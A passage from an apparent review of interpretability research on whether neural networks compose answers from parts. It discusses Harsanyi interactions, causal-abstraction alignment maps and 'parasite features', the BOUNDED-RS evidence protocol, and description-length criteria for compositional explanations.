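Li and Zhang, from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, tested this on networks for tables, images and three-dimensional shapes. They counted an interaction as important if it was at least 5% as strong as the strongest one, and found about 20–80 important interactions per input. The same ones often recurred, so a list of 30–100 interactions covered most of the important ones in a category. An interaction usually pushed the answer in the same direction each time it appeared. Two networks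 trained on the same task shared about 50–95% of their important interactions, with more agreement on the stronger ones. Random sets of the same size usually shared less than 5%.

Ren and colleagues, from the same group, studied three language models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. They used ten words from each of 1,000 sentences and found an average of about 29 to 51 important interactions out of 1,024 possible ones. They also proved that the number stays small under certain conditions, including that the model's confidence rises on average as more of the input becomes visible and doesn't collapse when parts are hidden. The condition that confidence rises on average held for 85–90% of the sentences.

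However, some simple rules produce many interactions. Suppose a network recognises sky if at least one of ten patches is blue. For an image in which all ten are blue, its output is 1 when any patch is visible and 0 when none is. Each patch alone has an effect of 1, each pair has an effect of 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, each group of three has an effect of 1, and the sign keeps alternating as groups get larger. All 1,023 nonempty groups therefore have an effect of 1 or −1. Li and Zhang avoid this by extracting OR relationships separately. Checking whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s can cause a similar problem, because every digit matters.

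Noise is another difficulty, because calculating the interaction of ten parts requires adding and subtracting 1,024 outputs, and small random errors in them can produce a large false effect. The number of runs also doubles with each extra part, so 100 words would need about 10³⁰ runs. Butler and colleagues scaled the search for sparse interactions to large language models in 2025, according to *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026). *INTER* (2025) applies Harsanyi interactions to models that process images and text, aiming to reduce false statements about the images.

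### What it means to hide a part

The results also depend on what replaces a hidden part. Suppose a model multiplies two numbers, both 1. If hidden numbers are replaced with 0, the output is 0 unless both numbers are visible, so the joint effect is 1 and neither number has an effect alone. If they are replaced with 0.5, the output is 0.25 with both hidden, 0.5 with one visible and 1 with both visible. The joint effect is then 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.25, and each number also has an effect of 0.25 alone. The joint effect is now a third of the total change in the output instead of all of it, although the model and the input are the same.

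Li and Zhang replaced hidden values with the dataset average for tables and most images, zero for handwritten digits, and the object's centre for three-dimensional shapes. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) describes other options, such as drawing replacements from the data with or without taking the visible parts into account, and warns that the choice can significantly change Shapley values. No option is right for every purpose. Replacing a patch with grey tests the effect of losing that patch, but the resulting image may be unlike anything in the network's training data.

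Even with a fixed replacement, different measures of interaction can disagree. *Representable but Unlearned* (2026) gives an example in which two parts have a joint effect only when a third is absent. Suppose "green" and "hand" together add 1 to the score for "beginner", unless "paint" is also there. In a sentence with all three words, the Shapley interaction index, an extension of the Shapley value to groups, averages the cases with and without "paint" and gives the pair an effect of 0.5. The Harsanyi interaction is 1 for the pair and −1 for all three words. These add up to the correct total of 0, but anyone who looked only at the pair would think the sentence had raised the model's score for "beginner".

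Interactions also depend only on outputs, so they can't distinguish a network that applies a rule from one that has memorised the same answers. The evidence that few interactions matter is therefore about the network's behaviour, not its internal parts. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023), also from Zhang's group, acknowledges that no theory guarantees that interactions match human concepts.

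### Three explanations of one photograph

Suppose a network classifies a photograph of a rocky pool as a swimming hole. The three methods might give these explanations:

| Method | Possible explanation | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron formula | A neuron for "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" is active and supports "swimming hole" | Switch off the neuron |
| CCE | The embedding is close to the sum of the vectors for "water" and "rocks" | Replace one vector and run the rest of the network |
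| Harsanyi interaction | The water and the rocks add 0.6 to the score jointly | Hide the regions in a different way |

All three explanations could be correct. The neuron may supply only a small part of the score, since the layer has 511 others. The two concept vectors may describe the picture well even if the classifier ignores one of them. The interaction measures an effect on this particular answer, but covering the whole pool with a grey patch can't show that the colour of the water matters.

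A researcher can use the formula to find a better replacement. Instead of covering the pool, they could turn the water blue and calculate the interaction again, with blue water as the "hidden" state. The result would measure the joint effect of the water's original colour and the rocks. If it is close to zero, the network may still use the colour, but the colour's effect doesn't depend on the rocks.

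## What evidence and criteria an explanation by parts must meet

Neuron formulas, concept vectors and interaction scores can all be correct without showing that a network built its answer from the parts they describe. Showing this requires evidence about how the network behaves, what it represents and whether it uses those representations, along with criteria for when explanations of the parts together explain the whole.

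### How each kind of evidence can mislead

Correct outputs are weak evidence of composition when the test demands little of it. In 1994, Robert Hadley distinguished three levels of systematicity, which Vegner and colleagues use to grade benchmarks:

| Level | What a system at this level can handle | Tests that require it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | New sentences in which every word has a position it also had in training | SCAN with a random split |
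| Quasi | The same, including inside embedded clauses | SCAN's longer sequences need at least this level |
| Strong | Words in positions they never had in training | COGS, and SCAN's "jump" test (without embedded clauses) |

A system trained on "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim" needs only weak systematicity to process "Mary loves John". Many image benchmarks require no more than this. In some, colour always belongs to the inside of a shape and never to its outline, so a network never has to apply a colour in a new way. Tests that supposedly measure the same ability can also rank the same models differently, as a 2023 study by Sun and colleagues, cited by Vegner and colleagues, found.

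A probe can mislead by recovering a property that is useless to the model. Vegner and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues, which found that probes can recover even a property that varies at random in the data.

Interventions test more directly whether a network uses a part, and causal abstraction makes the test precise. A researcher writes down an algorithm that the network might implement, such as adding two numbers digit by digit and carrying the 1. They run the algorithm on one input but replace an intermediate value, such as the carried digit, with its value for another input. If the network implements the algorithm, making the matching replacement in its hidden state should produce the same output as the algorithm. Since networks rarely store a value in a single unit, the researcher trains an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites the hidden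 state in new coordinates and puts the value in one or more of them.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that a network can pass this test for a rule it doesn't follow. Their example is an invented rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. To see how this can happen, suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first, g, is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". The second, n, determines the verb: a negative n gives "is" and a positive n gives "are". The model ignores g when it chooses the verb. Now let the alignment map use the coordinates u = g and v = n − g:

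| Subject | g | n | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| woman | 1 | −1 | 1 | −2 |

Replacing the u of "man" with the u of "woman" gives u = 1 and v = 0. Converting back gives g = 1 and n = u + v = 1, so the model writes "the man are". This makes gender appear to control the verb only because the map records number (n) relative to gender (g), so changing u while v stays fixed changes both. Changing g alone would have left the verb singular.

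Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature and found one for this rule in Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. This rule is implausible, but the same thing can happen with a plausible one. In Llama 3.1 8B, they looked for the carried 1 in sums such as 27 + 64. Using a linear map, they found two dimensions that let them remove the carry, which should turn 91 into 81. But deleting both dimensions lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This suggests the model barely needs them, although models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The direction that separated the inputs was also perpendicular to the one that changed the output, which again pointed to a parasite feature. For genuine agreement between subject and verb, the two directions could line up.

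A failed search for a part is also weak evidence that the model lacks it. Simpler maps, which only rotate the hidden state, couldn't isolate a carry in Llama at all, although the model adds almost perfectly. Llama might store the carry in a non-linear form that neither these maps nor the more complex ones can isolate, or it might add in some other way.

### A protocol for presence and use

In *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity*, Cao and Wang (2026) set rules for what a given mix of evidence allows a researcher to claim. Their protocol, BOUNDED-RS, takes a proposed explanation of a model's behaviour and returns one of four verdicts:

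| Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Unsupported | The tests find no reliable sign of the proposed representation or its use |
| Present-only | A probe can read the signal, but interventions don't show that the model uses it |
| Causal-use | A probe can read the signal, and changing it affects the output more than control interventions do |
| Undetermined | The evidence is incomplete or contradictory |

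They tried it on 96 sets of seven artificial sentences. The model has to turn each sentence into a formula that names the action, who performs it, who it is done to, and an adjective for each person. Every set has a simple active sentence and a target sentence that means the same thing but may be passive or contain a relative clause. The other five sentences each make one change, such as replacing one person or swapping the two people's roles.

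Cao and Wang fine-tuned T5-small on 64 of the sets. T5-small is an open transformer whose encoder reads a sentence and whose decoder writes the output. The training sets included passive sentences and sentences with relative clauses, but never combined the two. The model got every formula right on the other 32 sets, which included that combination.

They tested two explanations of this success, and both could be true. The "binding" explanation is that hidden states record which person fills which role, as in Smolensky's tensor products. The "geometry" explanation is that the information lies in relationships spread across the network, such as links between successive steps of the decoder.

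For binding, they transferred the role signal from one sentence to another, removed it, and copied it from the simple active sentence into the harder version. They compared each effect with controls, such as transferring the signal for the wrong role. Two further checks guard against misleading interventions. More than 60% of the altered hidden states must resemble natural ones, and more than half of the effects must occur on the sentences where the explanation predicts them.

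One set of sentences gave these results:

| Intervention | Effect | Effect of the control |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer the role signal | 0.512 | 0.181 |
| Remove it | 0.276 | 0.058 |
| Copy it into the harder version | 0.464 | 0.161 |

The advantages for transferring and copying were 0.331 and 0.303, both above the required 0.245. The role readout was 94% accurate, 71% of the altered states passed the check for naturalness, and 57% of the effects occurred where predicted. The verdict was therefore causal-use, even though the model got one of the seven formulas wrong. Correct outputs make up at most 4% of the weight in the decision, so they can't produce this verdict by themselves.

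The verdict on the binding explanation was also "causal-use" for the model as a whole. This held in five training runs, in the larger T5-base, and under all 487 alternative settings that still classified the calibration models correctly. On sentences from the SLOG benchmark, two runs gave the same verdict and one was undetermined.

Cao and Wang found no support for the geometry explanation. They considered 36 candidates of three kinds, but only the links between decoding steps were stable enough for the full test, and all 12 failed. Too few candidates of the other two kinds were stable, so the study does not show whether the model can do without them. To check that the search could succeed, Cao and Wang built models that depended on a known link between decoding steps. The protocol found the link every time, but they had no such check for the other two kinds. They also left out curved structures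 and circuits of SAE features, so their conclusion covers only the forms of geometry they searched for.

### How reliable the verdicts are

Cao and Wang compared three rules on 41 cases in which they knew whether the model used the signal. In seven cases it did, and in 34 it didn't:

| Rule | False causal verdicts (of 34) | True causal cases found (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Treat any readable signal as used | 13 | 7 |
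| Accept interventions without the validity checks | 7 | 7 |
| Full protocol | 1 | 7 |

The full protocol also declined to decide six cases, which is reasonable when the evidence is unclear. Since it found all seven causal cases, those six must be non-causal, and abstaining on them may explain much of its advantage over unchecked interventions. Seven causal cases are too few to show that the protocol rarely misses one. A protocol that missed one in five causal cases would still find all seven about 21% of the time.

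The protocol is least reliable at its main purpose, distinguishing signals that a model uses from those that are only present. To create models in which a signal was present but barely used, Cao and Wang weakened the decoder's access to the encoder, for instance by scaling it down to a quarter. The protocol classified only one of two new models of this type as intended in the binding tests, and one of three in the geometry tests. In the binding tests, it wrongly reported causal use for the other model.

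Some of the thresholds are also lenient. A role signal can count as readable even if a probe reads it slightly less accurately than it reads a word's position in the sentence. A stricter threshold could require the probe to read roles more accurately than positions.

All the models were T5 models, far smaller than current language models, and all the sentences came from templates. Ordinary text rarely contains pairs of sentences that differ in exactly one respect, so interventions on it would be harder to control. The protocol also can only test explanations that someone has already proposed.

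### A wiring diagram and its functions

Knowing that T5 uses a role signal doesn't tell us how the encoder produces it or what the decoder does with it. A complete explanation must describe each part and show that the descriptions together account for the whole. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) propose formal criteria for this in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*.

*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) describes a model as a wiring diagram plus the functions in its boxes. The wires show how information flows between the boxes, but not what the boxes do with it. Assigning each box a function, such as multiplying by a matrix of learned weights, turns the diagram into a working model.

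Any neural network fits this description, so a diagram alone doesn't make a network understandable. The parts also need meanings. For example, a wire might stand for brightness, with 0 for dark and 1 for bright. Tull and colleagues argue that decision trees and linear models are easy to understand because their parts have such meanings. A transformer's attention heads usually don't come with them.

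Gauderis and colleagues require two explanations of a model to agree. One starts from the model's diagram and gives each box an explanation, and the other describes what the function inside each box does. If a box is labelled "animal" but its function responds to colour, the two explanations disagree and the label is wrong.

The explanation must also be detailed enough for someone to rebuild the function from it. Gauderis and colleagues call this compositional faithfulness. For every box,

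d(f, f̂) ≤ ε

where f is the real function, f̂ is the function rebuilt from the explanation, d measures the difference between them and ε is the tolerance. Describing a box as "a mathematical function" is always true, but nobody could rebuild the box from it. The result also depends on which inputs d covers. An explanation might match the box on ordinary text and fail when a researcher changes a hidden state, so a causal explanation has to match under interventions too.

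Many explanations could meet these conditions, including a complete list of the weights. Gauderis and colleagues therefore prefer the one with the shortest description, measured in bits:

total length = wiring + functions + interpretation

The last term measures how hard it is to translate the functions into a form that a person understands. Splitting a large box into smaller ones usually makes the functions simpler but adds wiring, so the best diagram balances the two.

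### Untangling animal and colour

Gauderis and colleagues illustrate this with a small linear classifier that names an animal and its colour. It has 64 input features on three wires, which carry 8, 24 and 32 features. There are four outputs, two for animals and two for colours. In the tangled version, the first two wires feed a box that produces four numbers, and both the animal box and the colour box read them. The colour box also reads the third wire:

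```
tangled:     wires 1 and 2 --> shared box --> animal box
                                   |
                                   v
             wire 3 -----------------------> colour box

separate:    wires 1 and 2 --> first box ---> animal box

             wire 3 -----------------------> colour box
```

Suppose each weight costs 8 bits and each box or wire costs 16. The cost of the wiring and functions is then:

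| Version | Weights | Boxes and wires | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box for everything | 4 × 64 = 256 | 3 | 2,096 bits |
| Tangled | 128 + 8 + 72 = 208 | 10 | 1,824 bits |
| Separate paths | 128 + 8 + 64 = 200 | 9 | 1,744 bits |

Separating the paths removes one wire and the eight weights that connect the shared box to the colour box. The model's answers stay the same only if those weights had no effect, for example because they were all zero. Otherwise, removing them changes the colour predictions, and the new diagram is acceptable only if the change stays within the tolerance.

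The separate version has fewer weights and wires than the tangled one, so it is shorter however many bits each takes. It is not always shorter than the single box. If each box or wire took 80 bits instead of 16, the separate version would need 2,320 bits and the single box 2,288. Whether a model counts as one part or several can therefore depend on the encoding.

The table also leaves out the bits needed to explain the parts. Separating the paths saves 80 bits, so it improves the explanation only if the new parts take no more than 80 extra bits to explain. Here they should be easier to explain, since one path now deals only with animals and the other only with colours. But a short description can be hard to understand. Gauderis and colleagues prove that compression always helps if the encoding gives shorter codes to models that people find easier to interpret, but choosing such an encoding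 requires knowing in advance which models those are.

### Small errors in the parts can accumulate

According to Gauderis and colleagues, an explanation that rebuilds every part also recovers the behaviour of the whole. This is true when the parts match exactly, but a tolerance for each part doesn't guarantee it. Suppose ten boxes form a chain, each rebuilt with an error of at most 0.01, and each box doubles any error in its input. The error at the end can then reach

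0.01 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512) = 10.23

If each box halved the errors it received, the total would stay below 0.02. So researchers can infer little about the whole model's error from a tolerance for the parts unless they also know how much later parts amplify errors. They can check the whole model against a separate tolerance, as Gauderis and colleagues do when they compare a rewritten diagram with the original model.

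*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports a similar problem in transformers with a single attention layer, trained to find the largest of several numbers. Its method turns an explanation of a model into a proof that the model reaches at least a certain accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes such proofs as a way to grade explanations, since a more faithful explanation should give a tighter guarantee with a shorter proof.

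Even there, a key obstacle was that small errors with no obvious structure accumulated. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which all the errors have the same sign. A hundred errors of 0.01 could then add up to 1, whereas independent errors with random signs would typically add up to about 0.1. The paper suggests estimating the typical case instead, which could make the method practical for larger models but would give up the guarantee.

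### A flexible mapping can fit almost any algorithm

A more basic objection is that a sufficiently flexible alignment map can make a network appear to implement almost anything. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, without limits on the map, any algorithm that solves a task fits any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that:

- hidden states differ for every input;
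- every layer has some hidden state that leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough layers and units to match the algorithm's steps.

Roughly speaking, the map can recover the researcher's inputs from the hidden states, compute the algorithm's answer and return a hidden state that makes the network produce that answer. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

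This also happened in practice, even with networks that couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear, then uses it to choose one. With a non-linear map, the interventions matched the algorithm 100% of the time in models with random, untrained weights. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the largest model had learned the task.

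The non-linear maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on names absent from their training data. A map that had found how the network represents the order of names should work for any names. Researchers should therefore test an alignment map as they would test a network for compositionality, by leaving some parts or combinations out of the map's training data. They should also try the map on an untrained network, as Lepori and colleagues did with their masks.

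The general proof doesn't apply if researchers use only linear maps, but they may then miss values that the network stores non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model storing such a value non-linearly, so they might miss little. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* and *Parasite Features* both cite evidence that some networks encode information non-linearly. The parasite features also show that linear maps can create false connections, so the restriction isn't enough by itself.

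The description-length criterion is another defence. A map that contains a huge look-up table takes many bits to describe, so an explanation that depends on it should score worse than a simpler one. But applying the criterion requires measuring the interpretation's length, which Gauderis and colleagues don't do even for their toy classifier.

### What researchers have tried on real models

Gauderis and colleagues report no experiments on trained networks, but they use their framework to describe methods researchers already use and sort them by how closely a new diagram has to follow the original model. Transcoders replace one component at a time with a simpler one, and each replacement has to match its original. This makes the result easy to trace back to the model, but the method can miss a computation that spans several components.

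Attribution graphs are less constrained because only the replacement model as a whole has to match the original. A part of the graph may therefore not correspond to anything in the original model, so claims about single parts need a separate check, such as the Texas–California swap in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Researchers can also train a transformer with most of its weights at zero, so that its internal connections are simple from the start. But explaining that model doesn't explain an existing one.

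These methods test parts of the framework, mainly whether a simpler diagram can reproduce a model's behaviour and whether interventions have the predicted effects. Searching automatically for the shortest faithful explanation would also require efficient ways to measure length and faithfulness. Gauderis and colleagues suggest using tensor networks, which break a large array of numbers into smaller connected ones, and cite early results.

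Cao and Wang's T5 models would be a good test case for the full set of criteria. Researchers already have evidence that these models use a role signal. They could next describe how the encoder computes this signal and how the decoder reads it, then replace both functions in the model with versions built from those descriptions alone. If the explanation is right, the modified model should still produce the correct formulas for passive sentences with relative clauses, even if nobody used such sentences to write the descriptions.
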